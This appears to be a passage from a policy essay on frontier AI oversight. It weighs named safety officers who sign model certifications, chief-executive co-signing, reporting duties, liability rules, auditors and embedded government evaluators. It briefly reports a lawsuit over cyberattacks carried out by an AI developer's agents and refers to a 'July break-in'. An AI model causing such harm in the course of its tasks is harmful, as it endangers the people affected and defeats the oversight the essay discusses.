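A chief executive could set the release date, refuse the safety team more staff, and then blame the officer who signed. SB 1047 avoided some of this problem by requiring a top executive to sign. A regulator that prefers a specialist officer could require the chief executive to sign as well.

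When two people sign the same statement, the senior one can claim to have relied on the junior one. The chief executive and the finance chief have both certified American company accounts since 2002, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under that law, argued that subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

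The officer and the chief executive would do better to sign different statements. The officer could certify that the evidence is genuine and complete. The chief executive could certify that the officer had the necessary staff, time and access, list every request that the company refused, and accept the remaining risk. If the officer asked for three more weeks of testing and got only one week, the chief executive would disclose this in the signed statement. An outsider could also check the arrangement. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance.

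A duty to report disagreement to the regulator, like the one French pharmacists have, would help when the chief executive overrules the officer. For AI, the report would need to postpone the release automatically, perhaps by ten working days, because a regulator that hears on Friday about a release on Monday can do very little. The regulator would also need staff who can assess a safety case during the delay.

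Anthropic's draft federal bill gives a similar duty to outsiders. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An officer's belief that the testing was inadequate would not meet that threshold on its own.

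Separate statements and a duty to report would make it much harder to blame the officer for a recorded decision. They would do less about informal pressure, because if an officer agrees in conversation not to make a formal request, the chief executive has no request to list.

### Who would take the job?

The row over perjury suggests that some people would be deterred by penalties that do not apply to them. Most British financial firms have filled their senior posts despite personal liability, but the blame for an AI catastrophe could be much worse than for a failed bank.

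A company can offer to pay the officer's sanctions, or the law can excuse an officer who took reasonable care. These affect deterrence very differently, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a serious failure happens in 2% of years under a careful officer and 4% under a careless one. Without that defence, the authorities punish the officer after half of all failures, and the sanction costs €2 million. With it, they mistakenly punish a careful officer after only 5% of failures.

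| Rule | Expected yearly cost to a careful officer | To a careless officer | Gain from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence or indemnity | €20,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Company pays 80% of the sanction | €4,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Defence of reasonable care | €2,000 | €40,000 | €38,000 |
| Both | €400 | €8,000 | €7,600 |

The indemnity makes the job more attractive to everyone, but removes 80% of the deterrent against carelessness. With the defence, careful officers can expect to lose 90% less by taking the job, and they gain nearly twice as much from being careful. A regulator that wants good candidates should therefore offer the defence, and let the company pay legal costs but not sanctions.

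This depends on whether courts can tell careful officers from careless ones. If careless officers could produce enough paperwork to escape punishment in 90% of failures, their expected cost would fall to €8,000 and the gain from being careful to €6,000, far less than with no defence. That is a real danger in a field without settled standards. SB 1047's list of what the signer had read and tested would help, because the officer would have to write it before anyone knew whether the model would cause harm.

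### One officer, many countries

A residence rule like the one for QPPVs could put an AI developer's officer in Dublin, within reach of the European Commission's AI Office and the Irish courts. But if the company trains its models in Texas and makes its decisions in San Francisco, the officer may be the last to hear about a problem.

A residence rule therefore suits the incident officer better than the officer who certifies models. Somebody in Dublin can run a reporting system and answer the AI Office at night, but they can't easily judge whether a test environment in Texas is secure. Their refusal to sign might also keep a model out of Europe without stopping training and testing elsewhere. The July break-in showed that those stages can be dangerous too.

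Other legislation calls for a representative who need not be an expert. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill on liability for AI products, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent, and the EU AI Act provides for authorised representatives. An agent who can accept legal papers is useful to a court even without understanding the model. But even a requirement to have an agent is hard to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights from abroad and has no staff or sales in the country.

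One officer close to the training would work better for certification, provided other countries recognised the certificate as EU states recognise a QP's. Otherwise, one signature could expose the officer to claims almost everywhere. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, would apply in any state where a resident suffered harm or where people could access the model. That exposure is reasonable for a company with lawyers in every state, but not for an employee.

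Countries would also have to agree on who can judge the officer's competence. The AI Office already receives developers' safety frameworks, and the Department of Commerce would register evaluators under Anthropic's draft. California may act first, but Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Whichever authority judged competence would need examiners who have tested frontier models themselves, and would compete with the developers to hire them.

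### Company liability, auditors and embedded evaluators

A regulator could also leave individuals alone and put pressure on the company, or send outsiders in.

| Arrangement | What it adds to a named officer | Could it replace the officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the company | Compensation, without proof of fault | Partly, for harms the company can pay for |
| Criminal liability of the company | Public condemnation and court-ordered reform | No, it mostly acts after the harm |
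| Outside auditors | A check by people who don't work for the company | Partly, but they visit only from time to time |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily access without a company salary | Yes, if they can block a run or release |

The Future of Life Institute proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence, which is sensible when the company holds the evidence. Strict liability would also give the company a reason to listen to its safety staff.

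But the July break-in would probably have fallen below these thresholds, and no developer could pay for a large enough disaster. The bill also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. Taken literally, this would void liability insurance, so victims could be compensated only from the company's own assets.

Civil liability also works poorly if victims don't sue. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI instead of suing it. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. But an Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026 with OpenAI's support, would shield developers from civil liability for some catastrophes, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty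 liability*. If such a law passed and companies also had named safety officers, an officer could be personally liable for a disaster for which the company owed no damages.

Slabe proposes a new crime for companies, modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover an incident like the one in July if the harm were large enough.

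The proposal fits well with a named safety officer. The officer's records would be the obvious evidence of the company's precautions, and a company that had ignored its officer's written warnings would struggle to use the defence. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

Auditors can examine the company before anything goes wrong, but they depend on it for work. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel advising Newsom wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them itself. If the state assigned evaluations, a strict auditor would not lose the next job, whereas a strict officer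 on the company's payroll might still lose theirs. But an auditor won't know about changes that staff make to the network after the audit ends.

Evaluators who work inside the developer, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, would be there in April. Their value would depend on who pays them, what they can see and what happens when they object. An evaluator who can only write reports is much like a QPPV with a different employer, while one who can refuse permission is more like a QP who doesn't fear losing their salary.

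American meat inspection shows that the second arrangement is possible. Government inspectors work inside slaughterhouses, and the plant can't sell its meat without their mark of inspection. Inspectors can become too friendly with the people they see every day, so an AI regulator should move its evaluators between companies every few years. After an accident, a developer might argue that the evaluator had approved the model, which is a good reason to keep the company strictly liable even when an evaluator has signed.
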